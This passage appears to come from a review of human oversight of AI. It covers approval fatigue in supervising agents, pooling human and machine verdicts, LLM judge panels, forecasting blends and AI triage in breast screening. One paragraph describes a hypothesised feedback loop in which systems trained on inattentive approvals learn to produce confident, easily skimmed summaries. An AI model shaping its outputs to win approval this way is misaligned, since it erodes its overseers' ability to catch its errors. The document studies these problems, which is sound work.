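We can learn little from these experiments about people who supervise machines every day for months or years. Mitchell and colleagues argue that doing this work gradually makes people worse at it. They focus mainly on AI agents that ask permission before actions such as deleting a file or making a payment. The user has to follow the agent's plan, its tools and its intermediate results, which often appear faster than anyone can read them. After many requests for permission, users may stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue.

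Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, also says that this kind of supervision breaks down quickly, according to the technology news site The Next Web. He is describing his experience, not a measurement, and Mitchell and colleagues' paper reports no new data either. Its argument rests partly on programmers' own accounts of how dull it is to supervise coding agents.

"Fatigue" may also be misleading. A user who approves requests faster and faster may be tired, but may also have learned that the agent is nearly always right. They may miss its errors because errors are rare, which happens to rested people too. The Swedish nurses' ratings hardly changed over a long shift, so making many decisions in a row doesn't always make people careless. The cause matters because a break can help a tired reviewer but won't make someone who has stopped expecting errors look for them again.

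Mitchell and colleagues propose several ways to detect the problem. One is to watch for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, but the user could also have become quicker at the job. Planting known errors in the agent's work is a clearer test, since a reviewer who misses them is not checking properly. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that all such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to satisfy the measure rather than its purpose.

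Their argument about skill goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described the "ironies of automation" in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. This is plausible, but the evidence about AI is thin. Mitchell and colleagues cite early findings of weaker connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with an LLM, but these don't show that people became worse at checking an AI's work. Schlicker and colleagues cite an observational study suggesting that doctors who used AI during colonoscopies risked losing skill. In their own trial, physicians lost confidence within 40 cases but showed no significant loss of unaided accuracy, though a single session would be unlikely to reveal one.

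Jain's raters became more accurate as they gained experience of checking an AI's output, so this work does not always erode people's skills. However, they had to judge every sentence for themselves, and many did so without help. Someone who only clicks "approve" gets much less practice. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend that supervisors regularly do the underlying task without AI. Melbye, Rudebeck and Pasterkamp (2026), in *Chest auscultation*, similarly suggest that doctors with AI stethoscopes could keep their skills by comparing the machine's interpretation with what they hear.

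Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate their systems. If inattentive users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training may lead systems to produce more such summaries, which would make users even less attentive. Each step is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues did not measure the loop.

People may adapt to agents as they did to search engines, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent needs permission for actions in a plan already under way. A long trial could help to settle whether people adapt. Some supervisors would only approve an agent's actions, while others would also do part of the work themselves. After several months, both groups would face the same planted errors.

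## When does pooling separate verdicts beat the better judge?

When a person and a machine judge separately, a formula can combine their verdicts. For marks, prices and probabilities, the usual formula is a weighted average. A school grading essays might give the teacher's mark and the program's mark equal weight. Averaging takes little work, and nobody has to decide whom to believe about a particular essay, but the average can easily be less accurate than the better judge alone.

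### The error of a weighted average

Suppose the person's judgement gets a weight of w and the machine's gets 1 − w. The mean squared error of the average is

(w·b₁ + (1 − w)·b₂)² + w²·n₁² + (1 − w)²·n₂² + 2w(1 − w)·r·n₁·n₂

where b₁ and n₁ are the person's bias and noise, b₂ and n₂ are the machine's, and r is the correlation between the two judges' noise. The first term is the squared bias of the average, and the other three make up its squared noise.

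For example, a person might mark essays without bias but with a noise of 10 points, while a machine marks them 4 points too high on average with a noise of 3 points. If their errors are independent, r and the last term are both zero.

| Who marks | Squared bias | Squared noise | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Machine alone | 16 | 9 | 25 |
| Equal average of the two | 4 | 27.25 | 31.25 |
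| Average with a weight of 0.2 on the person | 10.24 | 9.76 | 20 |
| Five people averaged, then averaged equally with the machine | 4 | 7.25 | 11.25 |

The equal average is worse than the machine alone because it gives too much weight to a noisy marker. The best weight for the person is 25 / (100 + 25), or 0.2, by the same rule used to work out how far the car dealer should follow a colleague's valuation. With independent errors and at least one unbiased judge, an equal average beats the better judge only if the weaker judge's squared error is less than three times the better judge's, and here it is four times.

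The squared error of an equal average is the members' average squared error minus a term for how much they differ from one another, a result that *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) traces to work from the 1990s. In the example, that is 62.5 − 31.25 = 31.25. Averaging therefore never gives a larger squared error than the members have on average, but it can still do worse than the best member. Studies of pooling often report only the comparison with the average member.

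### More people or more machines?

Averaging several independent judgements divides the squared noise by the number of judgements and leaves the bias unchanged. Averaging five people's judgements reduces the human squared noise from 100 to 20, and their average should then get slightly more weight than the machine's judgement. With equal weights the team's error is 11.25, slightly above the 11.1 that the best weights would give.

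Running the machine five times and averaging the results would lower its error only from 25 to 17.8. Even a thousand runs could not bring it below 16, the square of its bias. Adding people would not remove a bias they all shared, either. If the five people also marked 4 points too high, the team's error would be 23.25, hardly better than the machine alone.

Bias shrinks only when the team adds a judge whose bias is different. A second machine that marked 4 points too low, with the same noise, would cancel the first one's bias and bring the error down to 4.5. If it instead marked 4 points too high, like the first, the error would be 20.5.

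Real models differ enough for some of this cancelling to happen. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, groups of three different models had 27.9% less bias than the average single judge on one rating task and 18.6% less on another. Mixing models helped more than mixing prompts or rating scales, and a fourth or fifth judge added little. Because the comparison is with the average judge, a team that already knew which model was least biased might have gained less from pooling.

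### Counting votes

When a person and a machine each answer only "yes" or "no", averaging cannot produce an answer in between. A rule based only on their overall accuracy can do no better than side with the more accurate one whenever they disagree. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) cites a theorem that such rules cannot in general beat the better judge.

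Adding a third judge can make the pooled verdict more accurate than the best judge's. Suppose the machine is right 80% of the time and two people are each right 70% of the time. If all three err independently, the majority is right 82.6% of the time, because the two people sometimes outvote the machine when it is wrong. If the two people always gave the same answer, they would outvote the machine whenever they disagreed with it, and the majority would be right only 70% of the time.

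LLM panels are closer to the second case. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine LLM judges from seven model families on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. Their votes held about as much information as 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes. On one set of questions, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On another, the best member beat the panel.

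*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) gives a formula for the accuracy of a panel with correlated votes. By that formula, nine judges who are each right 80% of the time would reach about 98% accuracy by majority vote if their votes were independent, but only about 82.5% if their votes correlated at 0.5.

Votes are more useful when each comes with a measure of confidence. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024) used logistic regression to learn how much each team member's confidence should count. A confident person could then outweigh a machine with low confidence, even if the machine was more accurate overall. In tests on classifying images and predicting the results of neuroscience studies, adding people consistently improved the team's performance, even when the people were less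 accurate than the machines.

Yáñez and colleagues point out that combining answers by confidence works only if people and machines are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, and if they find different cases difficult. Crowd workers and Claude Sonnet often struggled with the same items, which may be why combining their answers this way added almost nothing.

### Forecasts and the price of shared errors

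Correlated errors also reduce what an average can gain. The weaker judge deserves a positive weight only if the correlation between the two judges' errors, counting bias as part of the error, is below

better judge's typical error / weaker judge's typical error

In the essay example, the typical errors are 5 and 10 points, so the limit on the correlation is 5/10, or 0.5. As the correlation rises from 0 to 0.3, the person's best weight falls from 0.2 to about 0.1, and the lowest possible mean squared error rises from 20 to about 24. Above 0.5, giving the person any weight makes the marks worse.

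Forecasting offers good tests of pooling because the right answer eventually becomes known. *ForecastGym* (2026) combined the average forecast of four LLMs with prices from prediction markets, where people bet on events such as elections. It measured error by the Brier score, where lower is better. The score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not).

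| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Average of four models | 0.219 |
| Half models, half market | 0.189 |
| One-fifth models, four-fifths market | 0.179 |
| Market alone | 0.176 |

The one-fifth weight comes from an earlier study by Danny Halawi and colleagues, which found that a blend could beat both the model and the crowd. That weight did not work here. The scores in the table imply that the models' errors and the market's errors correlated at about 0.92, just above the limit of about 0.90, so no other positive weight would have worked either.

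If an event happens, every forecast below 100% was too low, however the forecaster arrived at it. Errors on yes-or-no events therefore correlate strongly even between people who have never met, so a correlation of 0.92 does not mean that the models copied the market. Because the errors correlate so strongly, pooling helps only if the weaker forecaster is nearly as good as the better one.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that, on busy prediction markets, combining its LLM system's forecasts with the market price was more accurate than using either alone. The system was less accurate than the market price, but the best-fitting combination still gave it about a third of the weight. On another benchmark, where the system was more accurate than the market, adding the market price did not improve on the system's forecasts. A weight fitted to past questions looks good on those questions, so a team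 should test it on new ones before relying on it.

An average of probabilities is also often too cautious. Suppose two forecasters start from even odds, find different pieces of evidence, and each arrive at 70%. Together, the two pieces justify about 84%, but the average is still 70%. Forecasters therefore sometimes push the average towards 0 or 100%. *AIA Forecaster* does this by multiplying the log-odds by about 1.73, which turns 70% into 81%. This improved the system's scores, but it makes a forecast worse if it was already on the wrong side of 50%. Pushing the average would also be a mistake if both forecasters had read the same article, since 70% would then be right.

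### Adding a much weaker judge

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), LLMs, three investors and an online crowd ranked 30 Kickstarter projects by how much money they would raise. The best LLM's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the amounts raised, and the best investor's had 0.45. Combining these two rankings gave 0.67, so adding the investor's ranking made the LLM's less accurate. Combining the two best LLMs' rankings gave 0.77, but a gain that small could be luck.

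If two rankings count equally, the correlation of their combination with the truth is roughly

(0.74 + 0.45) / √(2 × (1 + correlation between the two rankings))

The reported 0.67 implies a correlation of about 0.58 between the investor's ranking and the model's. The combination would have beaten the model only if that correlation had been below about 0.29. Giving the investor less weight might also have kept the combination from doing worse than the model, but the study included only equal-weight combinations of this pair.

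The study concludes that picking the best model is better than pooling, but it identified the best model only after the funding results were known. When the researchers repeated the test with 26 new projects, the models' new ranking had a correlation of only about 0.54 with the first. Someone choosing a single model in advance might well have picked a mediocre one, and one of the main reasons to average is to protect against that.

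Which judge is better also depends on what the team needs. The online crowd's full ranking had a correlation of only 0.19 with the result. But its five favourite projects raised 85% as much as the five most successful ones, compared with 50% for the best investor's favourites. An investor who can fund only five projects should care more about how much the top five picks raise than about the accuracy of the full ranking.

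### Pooling without a track record

Choosing a good weight takes past cases with known outcomes, and a team that has just adopted a new model may have none. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, look for a rule that such a team can safely use. The team can easily compare the AI's forecasts with people's, but it doesn't know how closely the AI's follow the truth. The rule must make some use of the AI and never do worse on average than the person alone, however good or bad the AI turns out to be within a plausible range.

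Such a rule exists if the AI's forecasts follow the truth at least a little and its errors are not positively correlated with the person's. If they are positively correlated, the rule exists only when

largest plausible shared error < smallest plausible link to the truth × share of error in the person's forecasts

Both the shared error and the link to the truth are covariances, which measure how much two quantities rise and fall together. If a quarter of the variation in the person's forecasts is error, and the AI's covariance with the truth is at least 8, the shared error must be below 2. This limit shrinks as the person's forecasts improve, so a team with a good expert has the least room to use an untested AI safely.

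Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation between the model's errors and people's on two sets of real forecasts. It was 0.963 on 181 questions from ForecastBench, a forecasting test, and 0.216 on the results of 43 social science experiments. They tried several prompts to make the errors less alike, such as telling the model to reason differently or to correct for likely human mistakes. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and task turned the correlation negative.

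That prompt was an instruction to give an unreasonable forecast in the opposite direction from typical forecasters. On the social science experiments, it moved the correlation from 0.216 to −0.338 and raised the model's squared error from 0.0285 to 0.0351. Even so, the combined forecast's error fell slightly, from 0.00510 under the ordinary prompt to 0.00490. People's adjusted forecasts alone had an error of 0.00524.

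The ForecastBench figure is hard to trust. The human experts' mean squared error was 0.514, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to every question. *AIA Forecaster* reports scores of 0.074 and 0.111 for superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, on two sets of questions from the same benchmark. The "unreasonable" prompt also more than halved the model's error on these questions. Something probably went wrong in matching forecasts to outcomes, and that alone could make human and machine errors look nearly identical. The social science figure is also positive and doesn't have this problem.

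Byun and Wilder's condition matters less once a team has a track record. If the team knows how the two sets of forecasts relate to the truth, any information the AI adds can improve the person's forecast, even when the person's and the AI's errors are positively correlated. But this relationship may change with the subject. When Byun and Wilder learned weights for combining forecasts on some topics and applied them to another, the results varied widely by topic.

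### Correcting a judge before pooling

If the school knew that its machine marked 4 points too high, it could subtract 4 from every mark. The machine's squared error would fall from 25 to 9, lower than with any of the averages in the first table. The school can estimate the bias by having a person mark some of the same essays. With 20 essays, the estimate has an expected squared error of (100 + 9) / 20, or about 5.5, so the corrected marks would have an expected squared error of about 14.5 instead of 9. Those 20 human marks improve the machine's marks on every later essay, whereas averaging needs a new human mark for each one.

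This works less well if the machine's bias varies from essay to essay, as it did among the LLMs that marked Brazilian essays.

Correction is more reliable when the team needs an overall figure instead of a verdict on each case. Prediction-powered inference takes the machine's average over all the cases and adds the average gap between human and machine on the few cases that a person also judged. Suppose the essays' true quality has a standard deviation of 15 points. An average of 20 human marks would estimate the whole school's average with a squared error of about (225 + 100) / 20, or 16. Using the machine's marks for thousands of essays as well reduces the squared error to about 5.5, because the gaps between human and machine marks vary less than the human marks do.

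*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) tackles a similar problem with yes-or-no verdicts, estimating how often a model's answers fail from a few human labels and many from an LLM judge. As with the judges that accepted too much faulty feedback, correcting for the judge's errors depends on its detection and false-alarm rates, and a few human labels give only a rough estimate of either. If people have labelled 10 failures and the judge caught 8 of them, its true detection rate could easily be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9.

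Their method estimates the failure rate and the judge's two rates together, but keeps the judge's rates within ranges that are plausible given the human labels. This adds a little bias but reduces noise. Compared with other methods, it lowered the squared error of the estimated failure rate by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when they estimated the judge's rates separately for each level of its confidence. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

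*BayesJudge* corrects the verdicts of people as well as machines. For each human rater, it estimates how often they answer "first", "tie" or "second" for each underlying verdict. For each LLM judge, it estimates position bias from the judge's verdicts on the same pairs in both orders. In a simulation with two human raters and two LLM judges, one with a strong position bias, the method predicted new verdicts better when it corrected both groups than when it corrected only one. Most of the gain came from correcting the machines.

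No method of pooling verdicts can settle whose judgement to treat as correct. *BayesJudge* used the verdicts of an LLM judge and the other raters to predict those of a rater whose answers it had not seen.

| Evidence used | Experts' verdicts predicted | Crowd workers' verdicts predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Other people only | 43.7% | 68.9% |
| LLM only | 59.5% | 39.2% |
| Both | 65.3% | 42.3% |

Pooling people's answers with the LLM's predicted the experts' answers best, but it predicted the crowd workers' answers much worse than other people's answers alone did. There were five crowd workers and only three experts, so the crowd workers' views dominated without the LLM, and adding it pulled the result towards the experts. A team that wanted to know what ordinary readers think would have got worse results by adding the LLM.

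### What the meta-analyses measured

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known evidence against mixed teams. This meta-analysis covers 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023, with 370 comparisons between a human-AI combination and whichever of the two did better alone. Effects are measured in standard deviations, and a positive effect means the combination beat both.

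| Comparisons | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something, such as text or images | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| People better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Combinations of people and AI outperformed people alone by 0.64. A hospital that isn't allowed to let an AI decide by itself could therefore still benefit from pairing it with doctors, even if the AI would do better alone.

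Two experiments by Cabrera and colleagues show the contrast in the last two rows. In one, people were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews and the AI was 73% accurate, but people with the AI's help reached only 69%. In the other, people were 81% accurate at classifying birds and the AI was again 73% accurate, but people with the AI's help reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

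However, these results are weak evidence about pooling. In more than 95% of the systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. That person's errors were no longer independent of the AI's, and the person could give the AI a different weight on every case. When a formula combines the verdicts, both judges answer separately and the weights come from past results. In the essay example, a person who always gave their own mark half the weight would raise the error from the machine's 25 to 31.25, which the right fixed weight would have avoided. But a person who sees the machine's answer can also recognise a particular case where it has gone wrong, which a fixed weight cannot do.

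The overall loss may also have depended on when and how researchers ran the experiments. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no clear effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined that analysis's 74 papers and found that participants typically judged about 30 cases without practice or feedback on whether they were right. Only 10 papers included feedback. The average effect was +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither figure was clearly different from zero.

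The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers, at +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. An explanation may help people only if they can find out when it was wrong. But none of the experiments assigned feedback at random, and the +0.30 is based on 24 comparisons.

The loss persists with better machines. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents search for, read and analyse experiments with generative AI. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 but did worse than the better of the two by 0.35 (interval 0.18 to 0.52). The 0.35 figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, but the result closely matches the earlier one, which came from almost entirely different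 studies.

Reviews of medical studies seem more positive, partly because they measure success differently. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found benefits for mixed teams in most of its 140 studies, but the studies defined effectiveness inconsistently. A team can do better than its doctors alone and still do worse than its AI alone. *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 meta-analysis of people working with LLMs, which found possible benefits that varied by task and were very uncertain.

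Berger and colleagues write that combining independent judgements with a formula reliably beats either judge alone. The neuroscience predictions and the busy prediction markets support this claim, but the Kickstarter rankings and *ForecastGym* do not. In both failures, one judge was clearly stronger, and the weaker one's judgements overlapped too much with those of the stronger to make up the difference.

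## Which ways of dividing the cases have worked?

Pooling saves no human time, because the person still has to look at every case. Under deferral, a rule sends some cases to the person and leaves the rest to the machine. For example, a company might let a program decide most expense claims and pass the others to an accountant.

### When to hand a case over

The company should hand a claim to the accountant when

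accountant's chance of being right − program's chance of being right > cost of the accountant's time

with the cost measured in errors. If a wrong decision costs €40 and a check by the accountant costs €2, the cost is 2/40, or 0.05. The accountant then has to be more than 5 percentage points likelier to be right than the program.

The usual rule is to hand a case to a person when the machine's confidence is low. Two hypothetical expense claims show how this can go wrong. The first is a receipt so faded that hardly anyone could read the total, so handing it over would probably not help. The second is a clear bill for a dinner for eight, which the program keeps because it is confident that this was a meal with clients. An accountant would probably notice the birthday cake on the bill and suspect a private party.

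| | Faded receipt | Birthday dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Program's confidence | 55% | 95% |
| Program's record on similar claims | 55% right | 70% right |
| Accountant's record on similar claims | 58% right | 92% right |
| Gain from handing over | 3 points | 22 points |

A rule that sends the accountant every claim below 80% confidence would send the faded receipt but not the birthday dinner, and both choices would be wrong.

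*Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) explains that early research on programs that could decline to answer assumed the same penalty for every case handed to a person. That assumption makes sense only if the person is about equally good at every case. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) instead trained a program simultaneously to answer cases and to decide which ones an expert should answer. The program can then specialise in the cases that the expert finds hard.

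To estimate the accountant's chance of being right, the company needs past claims with the accountant's answer, the program's answer and the correct answer. The accountant may also have information that the program lacks, such as from phoning the employee, and whether a call would help has to be predicted from the receipt alone. Such estimates can easily fail, as they did when researchers tried to route AI-oversight tasks. Much simpler rules have worked better in breast screening.

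### One reader or two

In Sweden, as in England, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. A trial called MASAI tested whether AI could decide which mammograms need the second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to ordinary double reading. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the procedure in the AI group:

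1. A program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read the examinations with scores from 1 to 9. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10, and the second could see the first one's verdict.
3. The radiologists saw the score from the start, both in their list of cases and next to the image.
4. On examinations with scores of 8 to 10, the program could also mark suspicious spots. The radiologists read the image without the marks first and then switched them on.
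5. The radiologists decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. For the 1% of examinations with the highest scores, their instructions were to recall her unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's images they would read. A person read every mammogram, and the program only selected which ones would get a second reading. It based this on the risk of cancer, without estimating whether a radiologist would be right.

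*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added two years of follow-up.

| | With AI | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
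| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and nearly the same number of false alarms. Nobody measured how much time this saved, and a radiologist reading alone may take longer over each image.

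The rate of cancers diagnosed between screenings was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to rule out a rise of 20% or more, and it did. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the 12% as an established reduction, which the data don't support.

The rise in sensitivity also needs to be interpreted with some care, because it depends on how many cancers doctors know about. Two groups of this size should contain about the same number, but 420 were diagnosed with AI and 355 without. Some of the extra 65 would probably have surfaced later, and a few might never have caused harm. Finding them raises sensitivity even if it prevents no cancers between screenings. If the AI group had also had 93 cancers between screenings, its sensitivity would still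 have been 338/431, or 78.4%.

Most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones, which are worth finding early. Each group had three low-grade in situ tumours, the kind most likely to stay harmless. If AI brought diagnoses forward, fewer cancers should turn up in the AI group at the next screening round.

### Triage, scores or marks?

The risk score separated the women well. Lång and colleagues give the figures for the first 40,000 women in the AI group.

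| Risk score | Women | Cancers found at screening | Women per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

This helps to explain why the radiologists lost so little by giving up most second readings. It doesn't explain why they found more cancers, since removing readers should not improve detection. The marks may have drawn their attention to tumours they would have overlooked. The scores may also have changed how much evidence they demanded. Lång and colleagues intended this, expecting readers to demand more evidence for low-risk women and less for high-risk ones. Sorting the examinations also made cancers, which are rare overall, fairly common in the high-risk list, and people usually miss fewer targets when targets are more common.

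The trial tested triage, scores and marks only as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a Korean study with no triage, in which one radiologist read each mammogram. Radiologists found 13.8% more cancers with AI support than without, which suggests that help with detection may account for a good part of the gain. To separate the effects, researchers could randomly assign some Swedish readers to see only the scores and others only the marks.

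The results also come from one reading centre with mostly experienced radiologists, one AI system and one make of mammography machine. The radiologists knew which group each woman was in. The AI group's lead in cancer detection was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% overall. Hernström and colleagues suspect that the radiologists learned to use the AI better over time, but chance could also explain the increase.

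### Other divisions of the work

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women in Germany. Two radiologists still read every mammogram. The AI labelled 57% of the examinations "normal". It also sent an alert when a radiologist cleared an examination that the AI had rated highly suspicious.

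With AI, the radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. The AI's alert came only after the radiologist's own verdict, so it could not influence that initial verdict. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, and 204 of the women whose alerts were accepted turned out to have cancer. The other reader might have caught some of these cancers anyway.

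The German comparison is weaker than the Swedish one because the radiologists chose when to use the AI, and used it more often for examinations that looked normal. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, so more than half of the reported gain depends on the statistical correction. Much of the gain also came from in situ cancers, whose detection rose by 68%. Detection of invasive cancers rose by 8%, which could be due to chance.

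In Scotland, the AI checked examinations after two people had read them. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, report that among 10,889 women it flagged 1,345 whom the readers had not recalled. People reviewed these cases, recalled 55 of the women and found 11 more cancers, an increase of 10.4%. Most of the reviews took less than 30 seconds.

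The extra check added work, so de Vries and colleagues simulated ways to reduce the number of human readings. In their main version, the AI replaces the second reader whenever it agrees with the first that a woman needs no recall, and people still recheck the scans the AI flags. This would still find the 11 extra cancers and leave the recall rate about the same. It would cut human readings by 31% if one person did each recheck, or by 19% if three did. They assumed that radiologists would read equally well with a different workload, and the women have not yet had the three years of follow-up needed to count missed cancers.

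Results were similar in Denmark, where one region uses AI routinely. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000, false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and the reading workload fell by a third.

### Letting people settle disagreements

A machine can also work as an independent second reader, with people deciding the cases where it disagrees with the first reader. In the earlier example of 100 items, the person and the machine disagree on 30. An adjudicator who settles 80% of these correctly gets 24 right, which brings the team's total to 84, compared with 80 for the machine alone. This takes 100 human judgements plus 30 adjudications. If the questions are yes-or-no, the adjudicator never sees the 10 items that both get wrong, because the two wrong answers agree.

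The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD tried a version of this with 55,581 women. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists could not see the AI's result while reading, and that examinations with a high AI score went to a consensus meeting even if no radiologist had flagged them. One radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (interval 0% to 9%).

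Simulations had predicted larger gains. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested a Google system on stored mammograms from 115,973 British women. They calculated that replacing the second reader with the AI would raise cancer detection by 17.7% and cut reading time by 32%.

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, then had people settle the disagreements. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, arbitrated 8,732 cases. The mammograms came from two London centres, and the AI was the same version. The cancer detection rate was 7.8 per 1,000 with the AI as second reader and 7.6 with two people, a difference that could be due to chance.

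Arbitration removed most of the gain from pairing a human reader with AI. The study included 371 cancers that doctors had originally diagnosed only after the screening, either before the next round or during it. Before arbitration, the first reader or the AI had flagged 124 of these, while two human readers had flagged 51. After arbitration, 31 were still flagged with the AI and 21 with two human readers.

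The arbiters overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer and 2,307 who did not. If they had accepted all of these alarms, they would have recalled about 25 healthy women for each extra cancer, compared with about four in the AI group's actual recalls. In 36 of the 84 overruled cancers whose position was known, the AI had marked the wrong place, so the arbiters had no good reason to accept those alarms. Three-quarters of the 93 women also had earlier mammograms, which the arbiters could compare with the new ones and the AI could not.

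The arbiters' decisions therefore look mostly reasonable, even though they led the team to miss some early diagnoses. Warren and colleagues suggest letting the AI use earlier images, showing its confidence in each mark, and telling readers afterwards which of its alarms were right. They did not test these changes.

Using the AI as second reader still saved work. First and second readings fell by 46%, after accounting for the 8.7% of examinations that the AI could not process. But arbitrations more than doubled at one centre, from 891 to 2,158, and rose by 22% at the other, which already arbitrated every recall. If an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading, the AI cut total time by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second.

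### Where to set the cut-off

The cut-off for raising an alarm largely determines how much work a machine saves. Kelly and colleagues also ran their system silently at two London services, with a cut-off based on older images. It would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After about two weeks, the researchers adjusted the cut-offs, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

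Extra recalls can easily use up the time a machine saves. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* estimates that if Norway's recall rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra work would take more time than replacing one of the two readers would save.

Software updates can also change which women get two readers. Another Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, found that the Transpara version the Swedish trial used gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. The newer version is better, but a programme that switches to it should check how many women end up in each group before relying on results from the older one.

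### Rules that learn from past cases

The deferral formula requires comparing the radiologist's and the machine's chances of being right on each case, which none of these screening studies did. Google DeepMind (2023) announced CoDoC, which learns when to rely on a medical AI and when to defer to clinicians. It learns this from past cases, using the AI's confidence score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis for each. If clinicians have done better than the AI on cases with scores between 0.4 and 0.7, for example, it sends them new cases in that range.

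On British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms than double reading with arbitration while missing the same share of cancers, and it cut clinicians' workload by 66%. In tuberculosis screening, it reduced false alarms for three of five commercial AI systems. Both tests used old data, and Google DeepMind itself called the medical setting "hypothetical".

Because CoDoC uses only the score, it could learn that the expenses program is overconfident at 95%, but it could not distinguish the birthday dinner from other claims scored at 95%.

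Later research has tried to make the rules more realistic, since most rules assume that an expert is equally reliable all day. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) built a system that tracks whether a person's recent decisions were right and sends them fewer cases when their accuracy drops. It did better than ordinary deferral at classifying photographs, reading chest x-rays and detecting hate speech.

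The experts in these tests were simulated, although for the photographs their changes in performance followed the records of real annotators. Real experts would be harder to track. The system gets information about a person only from the cases it sends them, so if it stops sending cases after a bad hour, it can't detect when the person has recovered. In breast screening, it can also take two years or more to find out that a reader missed a cancer.

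The direction of the drift is also uncertain. Mou and colleagues cite a workshop in which 197 radiologists raised more false alarms late in the morning than early, whereas the English readers recalled fewer women as a session went on. Nobody has yet tested a learned rule with real experts and live cases, so the simple Swedish rule has much better evidence behind it.

### People left with the hard cases

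If machines take over the easy cases, people will see mostly difficult or unusual ones. The large screening studies can't show how this affects people, because in every study at least one person read the easy mammograms too.

The cases left for people will take longer on average. German radiologists using the AI spent a mean of 39 seconds on examinations it had labelled normal and 67 seconds on the others. Leaving the ones labelled normal unread would have removed 59% of the AI group's examinations but only about 46% of the reading time. A manager who assumed that every examination took the same time would give the radiologists too many.

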